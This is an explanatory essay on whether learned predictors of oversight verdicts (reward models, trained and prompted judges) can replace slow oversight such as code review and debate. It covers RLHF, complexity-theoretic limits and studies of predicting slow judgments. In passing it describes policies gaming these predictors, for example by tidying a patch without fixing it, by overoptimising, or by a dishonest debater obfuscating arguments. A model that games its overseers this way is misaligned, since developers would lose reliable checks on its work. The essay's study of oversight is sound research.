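# When a learned predictor of oversight verdicts can replace the oversight process

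## What is an oversight verdict, and how is a model trained to predict it?

An oversight verdict is the conclusion, either accept or reject or a score, that a person or a system reaches after examining a piece of an AI system's work. The examination is the oversight process. It may be a glance at two short videos, or an inquiry in which a specialist runs programs, reads documents and questions people for days. Developers need many verdicts, mainly to train AI systems but also to check their output, and nobody can run a long examination that often. So developers train another model, a predictor, to give the verdict directly from the output, and they use its prediction in place of the verdict. Whether the prediction is good enough depends on what the process would have found and how much of that information the predictor can do without.

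### One verdict from start to finish

Suppose an AI coding system has written a patch, a small change to an existing program, to fix how an online shop calculates refunds. A reviewer reads the patch alongside the bug report, then runs the patched program on a copy of the shop's order records. It crashes because some old orders have no currency entered. The crash is a discovered fact, which she could not have learned from reading alone because neither the patch nor the bug report describes the state of the records.

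Next she questions the author, which may be the AI system itself or the engineer who set it to work. She asks why the patch skips every order from before 2020, and the author replies that a separate archive program handles those. This reply is testimony, a statement from someone in a position to know, which may be mistaken or self-serving. She then asks which part of the archive program issues the refunds, a question she could not have prepared because it depends on the author's reply. The author names a file. She opens it, finds that it only prints reports, and rejects the patch.

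The log of this review may hold only the patch, the bug report and the word "reject". A predictor trained on such logs has to produce the same word from the patch and bug report alone, without the crash, the archive file or the conversation. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) puts the difference into notation. A judge that works from fixed material computes $\hat{y} = J(x, C)$, where $x$ is the thing being judged and $C$ is the context that comes with it. An evaluator that investigates takes an action $a_t$ (run the patch, ask a question), gets an observation $o_t$, updates its state of knowledge $s_t$, and repeats. Its verdict is a function of the last state, $\hat{y} = g(s_T)$. A predictor computes $J(x, C)$ even when every verdict in its training data came from a full investigation.

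### Learning a reward from human choices

Most predictors in use today derive from a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reinforcement learning, a model called the policy produces outputs, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce the outputs that received higher rewards. In RLHF, the reward comes from a reward model, which predicts human verdicts.

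In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained a neural network to predict human verdicts because their policies needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and having a person reward all of it directly would be "prohibitively expensive". They wanted to cut the amount of human feedback by several orders of magnitude. A contractor watched two clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one, called them equal, or declared them impossible to compare. An answer took three to five seconds on average. The network learned to predict these choices, the policy trained against the network's predictions, and the contractor judged new clips of the policy's behaviour. All three processes ran at the same time.

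The same mathematics now serves for language models. Let $x$ be a prompt and $y_1$, $y_2$ two answers to it. The reward model gives each answer a number $r(x, y)$, and the method assumes that the probability of a person preferring $y_1$ depends only on the gap between the two numbers. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) states this assumption, the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, in its usual form:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

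If two outputs' scores differ by 0, each has an even chance of being preferred. If they differ by 1, the higher-scoring output has a 73% chance, and if they differ by 3, it has a 95% chance. Chess ratings work on the same principle. For clips of behaviour, Christiano and colleagues added up the predicted reward over each clip and compared the sums.

Training consists of making the observed choices probable. If $y_w$ is the answer the person chose and $y_l$ the one they passed over, the loss is the average over all pairs of

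$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

When the model assigns a 95% probability to the answer the person chose, the loss on that pair is about 0.05. When it assigns 95% to the other answer, the loss is about 3.00, and the training step sharply raises the chosen answer's score and lowers the other's.

This formula depends only on the differences between rewards, so adding 10 to every answer's reward changes no probability. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that the absolute value of a reward therefore has no probabilistic meaning. A reward of 4.2, for example, does not mean "accept". Anyone who wants to use such a model as a check, and not just to rank outputs, has to set a threshold using other data.

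The training targets also record people's choices, which may be wrong. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes preference data as judgments that people make under instructions, time pressure and possible ambiguity, and warns that a labeller may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. Christiano and colleagues made a crude allowance for error in their model by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random.

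Once the reward model works, the developers train the policy on $r$. The policy produces several outputs for a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the learning algorithm makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. No human takes part in this loop unless the developers collect new comparisons. If the loop runs too long against a fixed reward model, the predicted verdicts can keep improving while the outputs get worse, which researchers call overoptimisation.

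In 2017 this took few human choices, and people gave feedback on less than 1% of the policy's interactions overall. With 700 comparisons per task, simulated robots performed nearly as well as policies trained on the task's true reward. Results on the Atari games, which took 5,500 comparisons each, were more mixed. The method matched or beat ordinary training on some games, but on Qbert the policy never got past the first level. A robot also learned to do a backflip, for which the researchers had no reward function, from 900 comparisons made in under an hour.

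These savings are impressive, but the contractor reached each verdict after watching for a few seconds, without asking anyone questions or looking anything up. The predictor worked from a record of the same behaviour the contractor had just watched. The experiment shows that a network can learn to predict verdicts made this way, but how well a network could predict the outcome of the refund review remains unknown.

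### Four kinds of stand-in

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model does the labelling instead of people. As a result, "judge" can now mean either a model trained on thousands of human verdicts or one that has only been given instructions. Four arrangements are common, and they differ in the model's inputs and training data.

**A reward model that outputs a number** descends directly from the 2017 method. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on a family of reasoning models from the chip maker NVIDIA, describes a typical one. NVIDIA took an open language model with 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), added a linear layer that converts its internal state into a single score, and trained it for one pass over pairs of answers that people had compared. The resulting model takes a prompt and one answer and scores the answer without writing any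 reasoning.

**A judge trained to reason before its verdict**, also called a generative reward model, writes an analysis and then its scores. The one in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), also from NVIDIA, receives the conversation so far, the user's new request and two candidate answers. It discusses the strengths and weaknesses of both answers, gives each a helpfulness score from 1 to 5, and ranks the pair on a scale from 1 to 6. NVIDIA trained this judge with reinforcement learning, subtracting one point of reward for every point by which a score or the ranking differed from its label, and ten points for breaking the required format. The labels came from human preference collections and a synthetic set of safety examples. When the judge later supplied rewards, it received only the policy's final answer, not the policy's reasoning.

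NVIDIA's next model, described in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), kept this approach, but its judge also follows written principles, which let the developers steer behaviour in areas such as safety. The judge supplied reward throughout the main reinforcement learning stage and in a separate stage at the end. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that, for tasks with no mechanical check, DeepSeek replaced reward models that output a number with the policy itself acting as the judge. The policy trains in both roles, with rubrics (lists of criteria for a good answer) to guide its judging and only a small set of human annotations.

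**A prompted judge** has not been trained on verdicts for the job. It is given the output, instructions and perhaps a reference answer or a rubric, and it relies on what it learned as a general language model. *Nemotron 3 Nano* also used a prompted judge, an off-the-shelf model with 235 billion parameters, to grade the policy's answers to 12,000 questions about long collections of documents. Rubrics have made prompted judges more popular, because a judge can grade an answer one criterion at a time and developers can inspect the grades. But *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) argues that when the rubric is the reward, the policy trains towards any fault in the rubric.

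Experiments with prompted judges are a poor guide to what a predictor can learn from verdicts, because a trained judge can perform very differently from a prompted one. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compares policies trained against a 4-billion-parameter judge that was either trained on verdicts or used off the shelf. When the judge answered without reasoning first, the policy's rating peaked at 961 with the trained judge and 476 with the off-the-shelf one, on an Elo scale like that of chess. When the judge reasoned first, the trained judge again produced the higher peak, 803, but by step 460 that policy had fallen to 501, below the 542 of the policy with the off-the-shelf judge.

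**A judge distilled from a longer process** learns from the record of the process as well as its result. Distillation means training one fast model to reproduce the results of a slower system. In *JudgePanel*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had several large models evaluate pairs of chatbot answers independently and then discuss their disagreements. If the models still disagreed, a final judge decided. The researchers then trained a single 14-billion-parameter model on the transcripts. Given an instruction and two answers, this model writes the whole panel discussion itself before giving its verdict. From 20,000 pairs, they kept about 8,500 transcripts, all from cases where the panel agreed with a human label, so the model's training target was as much the human choice as the panel's verdict.

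### Where a predictor enters larger schemes

Scalable oversight is the problem of making verdicts reliable when the AI system knows more than the person judging it. Several proposals address this problem, and all of them can include a model trained to predict the verdicts.

In debate, AI systems argue for and against an answer, and a judge decides. The decision serves as the debaters' reward, but a human cannot judge every debate in a training run, so a model has to predict the human's decision. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes a variant called market-making, in which a single debater tries to change the belief of a judge that is a learned predictor of a person's judgment. Debate can also produce a reward for the answer itself. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026)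 tests this use, but with prompted judges.

In iterated amplification, which Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, a person answers a hard question by splitting it into parts and giving them to copies of a model. The model itself is the predictor, and it learns to give the combined answer in one step, without the splitting. The person then uses the improved model to answer harder questions, and the process repeats.

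*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) proposes recursive reward modelling, which applies RLHF in layers. People train assistants with a reward model, then use those assistants to evaluate work that people could not evaluate alone. The assisted verdicts train the reward model for the next system, so every layer has a predictor of verdicts.

### What verdicts cost

Christiano and colleagues estimated that about 5,000 comparisons in their Atari experiments took roughly five hours of labour, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing. They concluded that further savings on labels would bring little benefit. That holds for verdicts that take about four seconds. If each comparison took an hour, as the refund review easily might, 5,000 comparisons would cost about $36,000 at the same wage, and the actual cost would be higher because people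 who can review code earn more than the minimum wage.

Doing without a predictor would take far more work than training one. *Nemotron 3 Nano* generated 16 answers to each of 128 prompts at every training step, or 2,048 answers. At an hour per answer, one reviewer would need about a year of full-time work to judge a single step. Comparing all 16 answers with one another would have taken even the automatic judge 120 comparisons per prompt, or 15,360 per step. The developers therefore arranged the answers in a ring and compared each only with the next, once in each order, which still took 4,096 judgments per step.

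Oversight also takes time as well as money, and a training run has to wait for its rewards. You et al. note that the delays in an investigation add up when later checks depend on what earlier ones found, which limits its use in reinforcement learning. Developers usually avoid waiting for people by collecting human labels in advance, but Elasky et al. observe that these labels increasingly describe outputs the policy no longer produces. A predictor can score the policy's current outputs. Qian et al. distilled a panel of models with 260 billion parameters in total into a judge with 14 billion, which cut the time taken over 100 cases from 2.9 minutes to 1.5. A reward model that outputs a number needs even less computation, since it makes a single pass through the network for each answer and writes no text.

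## What can a predictor not know when the process has not been run?

Let $x$ be everything the predictor sees, such as the patch and the bug report in the refund review. Let $E$ be the evidence that only the oversight process turns up, and let $V$ be the verdict that follows from both, with 1 for accept and 0 for reject. Two patches can look alike to the predictor and still get different verdicts, because one crashes on the shop's records and the other does not. The best that any predictor can do is to give the share of such lookalikes that pass:

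$$p(x) = P(V = 1 \mid x)$$

### The error that remains

Suppose a predictor gives the score $q(x)$, and its error on a case is the squared difference between the score and the verdict. Its average error then splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(V - q(x))^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(p(x) - q(x))^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(V \mid x)\big]$$

The part with $p(x) - q(x)$ measures how far this predictor falls short of the best possible one. More training data, a larger network or longer reasoning can shrink it. The other part, the average variance of $V$ given $x$, measures how much verdicts differ among cases with the same $x$, and no improvement to the predictor changes it. For accept-or-reject verdicts the variance is $p(x)(1 - p(x))$, which is 0 when $x$ determines the verdict and 0.25 when the two verdicts are equally likely.

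Take 1,000 patches, and suppose that the predictor can tell only whether a patch looks clean or untidy. A full inquiry finds every fault.

| Appearance | Patches | Faulty | Best score $p(x)$ | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 600 | 12 (2%) | 0.98 | 0.0196 |
| Untidy | 400 | 88 (22%) | 0.78 | 0.1716 |

These scores are perfectly calibrated, so 78% of the patches that score 0.78 pass. But all 1,000 patches score above 0.5, so developers who use that as the threshold for acceptance accept them all. The predictor is then right 900 times and finds none of the 100 faults, the same result as accepting every patch unread.

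The variance shows more clearly how little the predictor has learned. If we know only that 90% of patches pass, the variance of the verdict is $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$. With the predictor's scores, the average variance is $0.6 \times 0.0196 + 0.4 \times 0.1716 = 0.0804$. A patch's appearance therefore removes about 11% of the initial variance, and only the inquiry can remove the rest.

Raising the threshold to 0.8 makes the predictor reject every untidy patch. It then rejects 88 faulty patches and 312 good ones, and still accepts 12 faulty ones. The number of correct decisions falls from 900 to 676, but the rule is still better for the developers if accepting a faulty patch does them more than about three and a half times as much harm as discarding a good one. They cannot use the scores to separate the 88 faulty patches from the 312 good ones, because all 400 have the same score. If the scores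 serve as a reward, tidying a patch without fixing it also increases the policy's reward.

### Why a better model does not help

A prediction computed from $x$ alone carries at most as much information about the verdict as $x$ does, however capable the model. This follows from the data-processing inequality, which states that processing data cannot increase the information it carries about something else.

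*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) applies this inequality to language models that act as judges. In one of its examples, a user asked what it costs on average to add a second floor to a house. An AI assistant retrieved three passages and answered that they did not allow an estimate. The researchers gave a prompted judge only this answer, which was careful and fluent, three times, and each time it found nothing wrong. When they added the passages, which are needed to see the error, the judge pointed to one that gives a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

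Training that judge on verdicts would not have given it the passage. It could have learned how often such refusals are wrong, which is $p(x)$, but not whether this one was. Kumar and colleagues propose that an evaluator is adequate for a task when its input distinguishes the cases that deserve different verdicts. In the notation above, that means the variance of $V$ given $x$ is zero.

A predictor can also use knowledge stored in its weights, so the inequality limits its prediction to the information in $x$ and the weights together. Suppose a predictor has trained on a thousand reviews of patches for the same online shop. Many of those patches crashed on old orders with no currency, so the predictor may have learned to mark down any patch that assumes every order has one. The first reviewer had to run a program to discover that some orders had no currency, but the predictor can use that information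 without running anything.

This knowledge goes out of date. If an engineer fills in the missing currencies, the predictor will keep rejecting patches that now work, while a reviewer who runs them will see that they do. Some facts also belong to a single case, such as which file the author will name when the reviewer asks about refunds, so the predictor could not have learned them in training. Kumar and colleagues call a judge's world knowledge a partial and unreliable channel, and in their tests a more expensive judge did not make up for a missing source.

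### Outside evidence and derivable evidence

Some of what a process discovers is already implied by $x$, and the rest is outside evidence, meaning facts that nobody could work out from $x$, however long they thought. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives a simple example in which two debaters cannot usefully argue over whether a coin landed heads or tails if nobody ever reveals the coin. The best prediction is 0.5, and the variance of the outcome stays at 0.25 however large the network is.

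Derivable evidence is any conclusion that follows from $x$ but takes work to reach. An error in a written proof is derivable because the whole proof is on the page and a patient reader will find the faulty step. In this case, the variance of $V$ given $x$ is zero, so $p(x)$ is either 0 or 1. If a predictor gives the proof a score of 0.7, its error comes entirely from the gap between $q(x)$ and $p(x)$, which more computation can close.

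Whether a fact is outside evidence or something the predictor could derive depends on what $x$ contains. The result of running a program is usually outside evidence because it depends on data, libraries and settings that the predictor does not see. If $x$ included all of those, a predictor could in principle trace the program line by line and derive the result. In the refund review, a predictor that reasons for longer might work out that the patch will crash on any order without a currency, but it cannot work out whether the shop has such orders. Developers could add that fact to $x$ by attaching the relevant records or a log of the crash, but somebody has to know which records matter.

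Many investigations mix the two kinds. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a debate over a large code change. The reviewing AI claims that a certain function returns a wrong value, and the coding AI defends the function by tracing through it. The reviewer disputes one step of the trace, a call to a library. The coding AI cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the version in production differs from the documented one. A human judge can settle that by checking the version number. Most of the argument could be derived from the code, and it led to the one outside fact that the answer depended on. A predictor that skips the debate lacks both that fact and the reasoning that would have shown it mattered.

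### How much work derivable evidence can take

An argument from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory they need, suggests that even a very large network cannot always work out the derivable part by itself.

The class P contains the questions that a program can answer in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows like some fixed power of the question's length, such as $n^2$, and not exponentially, like $2^n$. NP contains the questions for which a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, even if finding one is hard. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge of a debate with a polynomial-time program $H$ and ask which questions the debate can then decide. If $H$ answers the question $q$ directly, the result is P. If one AI system offers a statement $s_0$ and $H$ checks it, the result is NP. A second system that tries to refute $s_0$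 extends the range further, and with a polynomial number of alternating statements the true answer is "yes" exactly when

$$\exists s_0\, \forall s_1\, \exists s_2 \cdots \; H(q, s_0, s_1, s_2, \ldots) = 1$$

In words, the first debater has an opening that wins whatever the opponent replies. Irving and colleagues show that debates of this kind can answer every question in PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The result assumes optimal play, where both debaters always find the best statement available.

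Their example is counting the primes below $2^{100}$, a range of about $10^{30}$ numbers. Alice states a total and a count for each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong too, and Bob points to it. Alice then gives counts for the two halves of that half, and so on. After about 100 rounds, the dispute is over whether a single number is prime. The judge can check that quickly, and otherwise only has to add and subtract.

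The judge may need even less than that. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) describe a debate in which one debater writes out the result of every step in a computation, and the other points to a step that does not follow. The judge reads the pointer, the result of that step and the two values that went into it, which comes to 23 bits for a computation of about a million steps. They prove that a judge who reads a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length can decide everything that efficient debate can decide. So the evidence that a process contributes can be tiny, and its value comes from the work that went into finding it.

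Now suppose a predictor sees only the question, without the debate. The questions come from one of the hardest problems in PSPACE, and the judge is chosen so that the verdict under optimal play is always the correct answer. Suppose also that for every question length there is a predictor that always gives this verdict, and that its size grows only polynomially with the length. A network of this kind is a circuit, a fixed arrangement of simple operations. The predictors would therefore put all of PSPACE inside P/poly, the class of problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve.

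Complexity theorists think this is false. If it were true, every question about perfect play in a long board game would have a short proof that a polynomial-time program could check using random numbers. Better training does not get around the argument, because P/poly allows any setting of the weights, including ones that no feasible training run would find.

Nobody has proved that PSPACE lies outside P/poly, and events in 2026 gave some reason for caution about such unproved beliefs. In October OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, a conjecture about how long it takes to solve 3-SAT, a standard type of logic puzzle. Scott Aaronson writes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that this lowered his confidence that P differs from NP from 97% to 95%. His confidence rose to 96% in November, after Anthropic and OpenAI proved an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. Neither result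 comes close to settling whether PSPACE lies outside P/poly. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that the 3-SAT algorithm does not speed up other hard problems such as the travelling salesman. The algebraic proof does not separate the traditional complexity classes, according to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026).

### Why ordinary cases may be easier

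The PSPACE argument rules out a small predictor that is right on every case, but it doesn't rule out one that is right on nearly all the cases developers meet, which is usually enough for them. Lance Fortnow makes the same point about P and NP in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), where he says the two classes could differ while "SAT solvers and neural nets" still work well on the problems people care about. Coding systems do not normally write patches to be hard to judge, but that may change once a policy trains against the predictor, since the policy then gains from any case the predictor gets wrong.

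The assumption of optimal play also matters. Irving and colleagues present their complexity results only as analogies and do not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. Real debaters are networks of limited size. If the debaters and the judge are all of polynomial size, the debate has a polynomial number of rounds, and nobody looks anything up, then a single polynomial-size network could contain copies of all three and reproduce every verdict by running the debate internally. This network would need about as much computation as the debate, so it would save nothing. But its possibility means that, for real systems, the loss of derivable evidence depends on how much computation the predictor uses. Developers can recover some of that evidence with a larger predictor or longer reasoning, but they cannot recover outside evidence this way.

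Debaters of limited size may also fail to find the evidence themselves. In the obfuscated arguments problem, a dishonest debater splits an easy question into subclaims so hard that its honest opponent cannot find the false one, even when both know that one is false. In the protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the opponent assigns a probability to each subclaim instead of having to find the flaw. The debater who made the argument must then show that one of those probabilities is too high or too low. If neither side can locate the flaw, the opponent can win by giving many subclaims low probabilities. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the opponent needs only somewhat more computation than the debater it faces, but the protocol rejects some correct arguments whose conclusions would change with a small shift in the probabilities. When finding the flaw is too hard, this process falls back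 on calibrated estimates, much as a predictor does from the start.

The PSPACE argument also does not apply to a predictor that reads the debate before giving its verdict. Irving and colleagues expect such a predictor to need less skill than the debaters, because they assume judging a debate is easier than taking part in one. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) describes one such predictor, a GPT-4-Turbo model trained on human verdicts about debates over short stories. It could read only the parts of each story that the debaters quoted. On held-out transcripts, it was more accurate and better calibrated than the off-the-shelf model. The trained model replaces the human judge, but the debaters still have to run, and their quotations supply the outside evidence.

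### When averaging many verdicts beats a new one

So far we have assumed that the verdict is correct, but reviewers make mistakes. One may be tired, and another may test the patch on a sample of orders that happens to contain none of the bad ones. A predictor trained on thousands of verdicts learns something close to their average, in which the reviewers' independent mistakes tend to cancel out. Irving and colleagues allow for this when they write that supervised learning cannot go beyond its training data "except by removing unsystematic errors". In some cases, a prediction may therefore be more accurate than a new run of the oversight process.

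Suppose each case deserves some score $G$, and a single review gives $G$ plus a random error with variance $\sigma^2$. Let $\tau^2$ be the average variance of $G$ among cases that look the same to the predictor. The average squared error is $\sigma^2$ for a single review and $\tau^2$ for an ideal predictor, so the predictor is more accurate when $\tau^2 < \sigma^2$. Averaging $k$ independent reviews of the same case reduces the average squared error to $\sigma^2 / k$, so the ideal predictor is as accurate as the average of $\sigma^2 / \tau^2$ reviews. For example, if $\sigma$ is 2 points and $\tau$ is 1 point, the predictor is as accurate as the average of four reviews.

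The robot and Atari experiments of Christiano and colleagues are a favorable case for the predictor, because there was little outside evidence for it to miss. The researchers assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. If so, and if half of those random answers are wrong, a single human choice has a 5% chance of error from this cause alone. A network that has learned the underlying pattern does not have to repeat those errors.

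This advantage can be misleading when outside evidence matters, as the 1,000 patches show. Suppose the inquiry now gets a random 15% of both good and faulty patches wrong. Running it once per patch gives 850 correct verdicts. A predictor trained on many of these noisy verdicts still scores both groups above 0.5, so it accepts everything and is right 900 times. The predictor is more accurate, but it catches none of the 100 faulty patches, while the noisy inquiry catches 85 and wrongly rejects 135 good ones. Developers who want to keep faulty refund code out of the shop would still choose the inquiry.

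Averaging also does not remove errors that the evaluators share, such as a tendency to favor confident answers. Arnesen and colleagues found a strong bias of this sort in the untrained GPT-4-Turbo. When it judged a consultancy, in which one AI system argues for an answer and nobody replies, it agreed with the consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant was assigned the correct answer in only half the cases. Averaging more verdicts of the same kind would not have corrected this. One of their remedies was to run two consultancies, one for each answer, and average the results, so that the judge's bias toward agreeing counts equally for both sides.

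Developers can estimate how much of a predictor's error comes from noise by running the full process twice, independently, on the same cases. For accept-or-reject verdicts, half the rate of disagreement between the two runs equals the average variance due to noise. If two reviewers disagree on 6% of patches, noise contributes 0.03 to the squared error of any predictor scored against a single review. An ideal predictor's remaining error comes from differences between cases that $x$ does not reveal.

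## How well have the conclusions of slow human inquiries been predicted?

Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018), at the University of Oxford and the research organisation Ought, tried to train models to predict what people conclude after they have had time to think or look things up. They were interested partly because iterated amplification requires a fast model to reproduce the answers of a slower process. Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments* explains that a judgment that takes five hours of research yields only one training example. *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* therefore tested whether models could learn from many quick guesses and only a few slow judgments.

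### Quick guesses and slow judgments

People judged claims in two tasks. In the Fermi task, they judged whether one quantity was smaller than another, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg. They could calculate but not look anything up. In the Politifact task, they judged whether a statement by a US politician or journalist was true, and they could search the web. The fact-checking site PolitiFact supplied the statements and the correct answers.

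Each person gave a probability three times per question. On Fermi questions they had 15 seconds for the first, another 60 seconds to revise it, and then another 180. On Politifact the three periods lasted 30, 90 and 360 seconds. So people had at most four and a quarter minutes to reach their "slow" judgment on Fermi questions, and eight minutes on Politifact. More than 800 people gave about 25,000 judgments.

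Evans and colleagues had the models predict the probability that a particular person gave in the slow judgment, whether or not that judgment was right, and scored the predictions by squared error. To imitate a developer who can collect only a few slow judgments, they hid most of the slow judgments from the models during training. Under the heaviest masking, they kept slow judgments for only 3% of person-question pairs.

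| Prediction of the slow judgment | Fermi error | Politifact error |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.138 | 0.137 |
| Best model, heaviest masking | 0.112 | 0.127 |
| Best model, no masking | 0.098 | 0.123 |
| Average judgment, given the correct answer | 0.111 | 0.112 |

With heavy masking, the best models had 19% less error than always answering 50% on Fermi and 7% less on Politifact. Both models relied on other people's answers to the same question, which they could do because questions in the test set could also appear in training. One was a regression that pooled everyone's judgments of a question and did not use its wording. The other predicted a person's judgments from those of similar people, as a film service predicts a customer's ratings. Neither model reasoned about the questions or researched them, so it is hard to explain the gap by the fact that Fermi questions need mostly thought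 and Politifact statements need research. Evans and colleagues point out that such models cannot handle a question nobody has answered yet, which is what a reward model has to do for every new output.

The last row of the table shows how well a model could have done by knowing the correct answer and how people tend to respond to true and false statements. This would have beaten every model on Politifact. On Fermi, the best model without masking did better than this, presumably because people make similar mistakes on the same question and the model had learned them. A predictor of human conclusions becomes more accurate by reproducing such mistakes, even where developers would prefer the truth.

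Evans and colleagues reported serious problems with their dataset. Slow judgments were more accurate than fast ones, but by less than they had hoped. They could not distinguish differences in participants' skill from noise, or rule out that the best two-thirds were equally good. With fewer than 2,500 questions per task, the language models they tried to fine-tune overfitted, memorising the training examples without learning anything general.

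Evans's *Predicting Slow Judgment* describes an earlier pilot, which suggests that extra time helped people only a little. The average of people's quickest judgments of each question was right on 59% of Fermi questions and 56% of Politifact statements. With the slowest judgments, made after up to 320 seconds for Fermi and 540 for Politifact, these figures rose to 79% and 65%. On Politifact, individuals' squared error tended to rise with time because their confidence grew more than their accuracy justified. The pilot is a poor model of the refund review because its inquiry left people so unsure.

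The 2018 result is therefore weak evidence of what today's language models could do. These models can process the text of the question and draw on knowledge from training that the 2018 models lacked. Evans and colleagues expected predictions to improve with a strong language model that could work out the correct answers. They also suggested harder tasks, far more data and a record of each step in people's deliberation.

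### Forecasting a researcher's findings

People can act as predictors too. In *Amplifying Generalist Research via Forecasting*, Lagerros, Goldhaber and colleagues (2019) asked forecasters to predict the conclusions of Elizabeth Van Nostrand, an independent researcher known for checking claims in non-fiction books. She picked ten claims from a history of European industrialisation, including that pre-industrial Britain's legal climate favoured industry more than continental Europe's. She spent three minutes on a first estimate of how likely each claim was to be true. The forecasters then predicted the estimate she would give after about 45 minutes of research on each claim. She researched eight of the claims in six hours, choosing them at random so that the forecasters had reason to work on all ten.

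The main group had 19 people, mostly from a mailing list for forecasting experiments. Their average forecast scored −0.5 on a logarithmic scale where 0 is perfect, roughly the score for giving a 70% chance to an event that then happens. Van Nostrand's own three-minute estimates scored about −4, comparable to giving such an event a 5% chance. A second group, of online crowdworkers, also scored about −4, but they spent less effort and did not know whose conclusions they were predicting.

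A prediction from the main group cost about 20% more than asking Van Nostrand directly, and each dollar spent on the forecasters bought about 72% as much information as a dollar spent on her. The project aimed to find out whether such forecasts could be accurate at all, and was presented as an exploration rather than a rigorous experiment.

Even the forecasters' accuracy is hard to generalise to a trained predictor. They had weeks to work and could look things up. According to a survey, they spent an average of about 30 minutes per claim, so they were running small inquiries of their own. Van Nostrand also received their sources and models before she began, with explicit predictions and opinions removed, which may have drawn her conclusions towards theirs. Most of the improvement came from the first two forecasts on each claim. Lagerros and colleagues suggest that these may have helped mainly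 by making an overconfident first estimate less certain, which would require little knowledge of what she would find.

They did check how stable her conclusions were. She spent three more hours on each of two claims, and a week later she reread her notes on the others and gave new estimates. The results were highly consistent. But her notes covered only the sources she had chosen the first time, so rereading them cannot show how much a second, independent inquiry would have differed.

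Metaculus' *Amplified forecasting* (2020) used the same design. In it, 23 people forecast one person's informed prediction about the computing power of future AI training runs, but the question closed as "ambiguous", so nobody could score the forecasts.

Forecasts of scientific experiments provide more data and test how well experience can make up for missing outside evidence. A study's description isn't enough to determine how its participants will behave, but experts have seen many similar studies. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, the average forecast of 208 academic experts had a correlation of 0.77 with the measured effects of 15 treatments, so it accounted for about 59% of the variation in effects (the square of the correlation). Averaging mattered, since the average forecast did better than 96% of the individual forecasters.

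A high correlation can also hide a shared error. If every forecast were twice the true effect, the correlation would be perfect. In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt studied 53,298 forecasts from 100 projects and found that average forecasts were quite predictive of the results but forecasters overestimated the effects. Developers could tolerate such an error if they only wanted to rank outputs, but it would matter if they accepted every output above a fixed score.

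### Court verdicts and the facts written after them

A trial resembles the refund review more closely than any of these tasks does. Witnesses testify, lawyers question them, and a judge decides which account to believe. Courts also publish many decisions, and researchers have trained models on them, often reporting high accuracy.

Many of these models, however, take their input from the judgment, usually from its facts section. The judge writes this section after the hearing, already knowing the verdict, and includes findings about what happened. If the section states that an employee never told her manager about an injury, the judge may have learned that from cross-examination and mentioned it because it decided the case. A model given that sentence is using evidence that the judicial process produced.

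In *Legal Judgment Prediction* (2023), Masha Medvedeva and Pauline McBride surveyed more than 150 papers and concluded that only about 7% of them did what they set out to do, which was to predict court decisions. Most of the rest identified or classified the outcomes of cases that judges had already decided.

Some systems do use earlier documents. *JURI SAYS* (Medvedeva, Xu and colleagues) describes a website that predicts decisions of the European Court of Human Rights from "communicated cases", which the court publishes early in the proceedings, often many years before it decides. A later paper by the same group, *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications of the European Court* (Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues), distinguishes such forecasting from classifying past judgments.

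Performance fell when that group replaced text from final judgments with documents from before the decision, according to *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues, 2026). The paper adds that the drop can have two causes, because the model loses phrases that give away the verdict but may also lose relevant facts that the early documents leave out. COHUBICOL, a research project on computational law, likewise warns users of *JURI SAYS* that its predictions rest on a partial account of what the judge considered. Both losses matter to someone deciding whether to skip a hearing, since neither the phrases nor the missing facts would be available.

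### How much the judge's findings add

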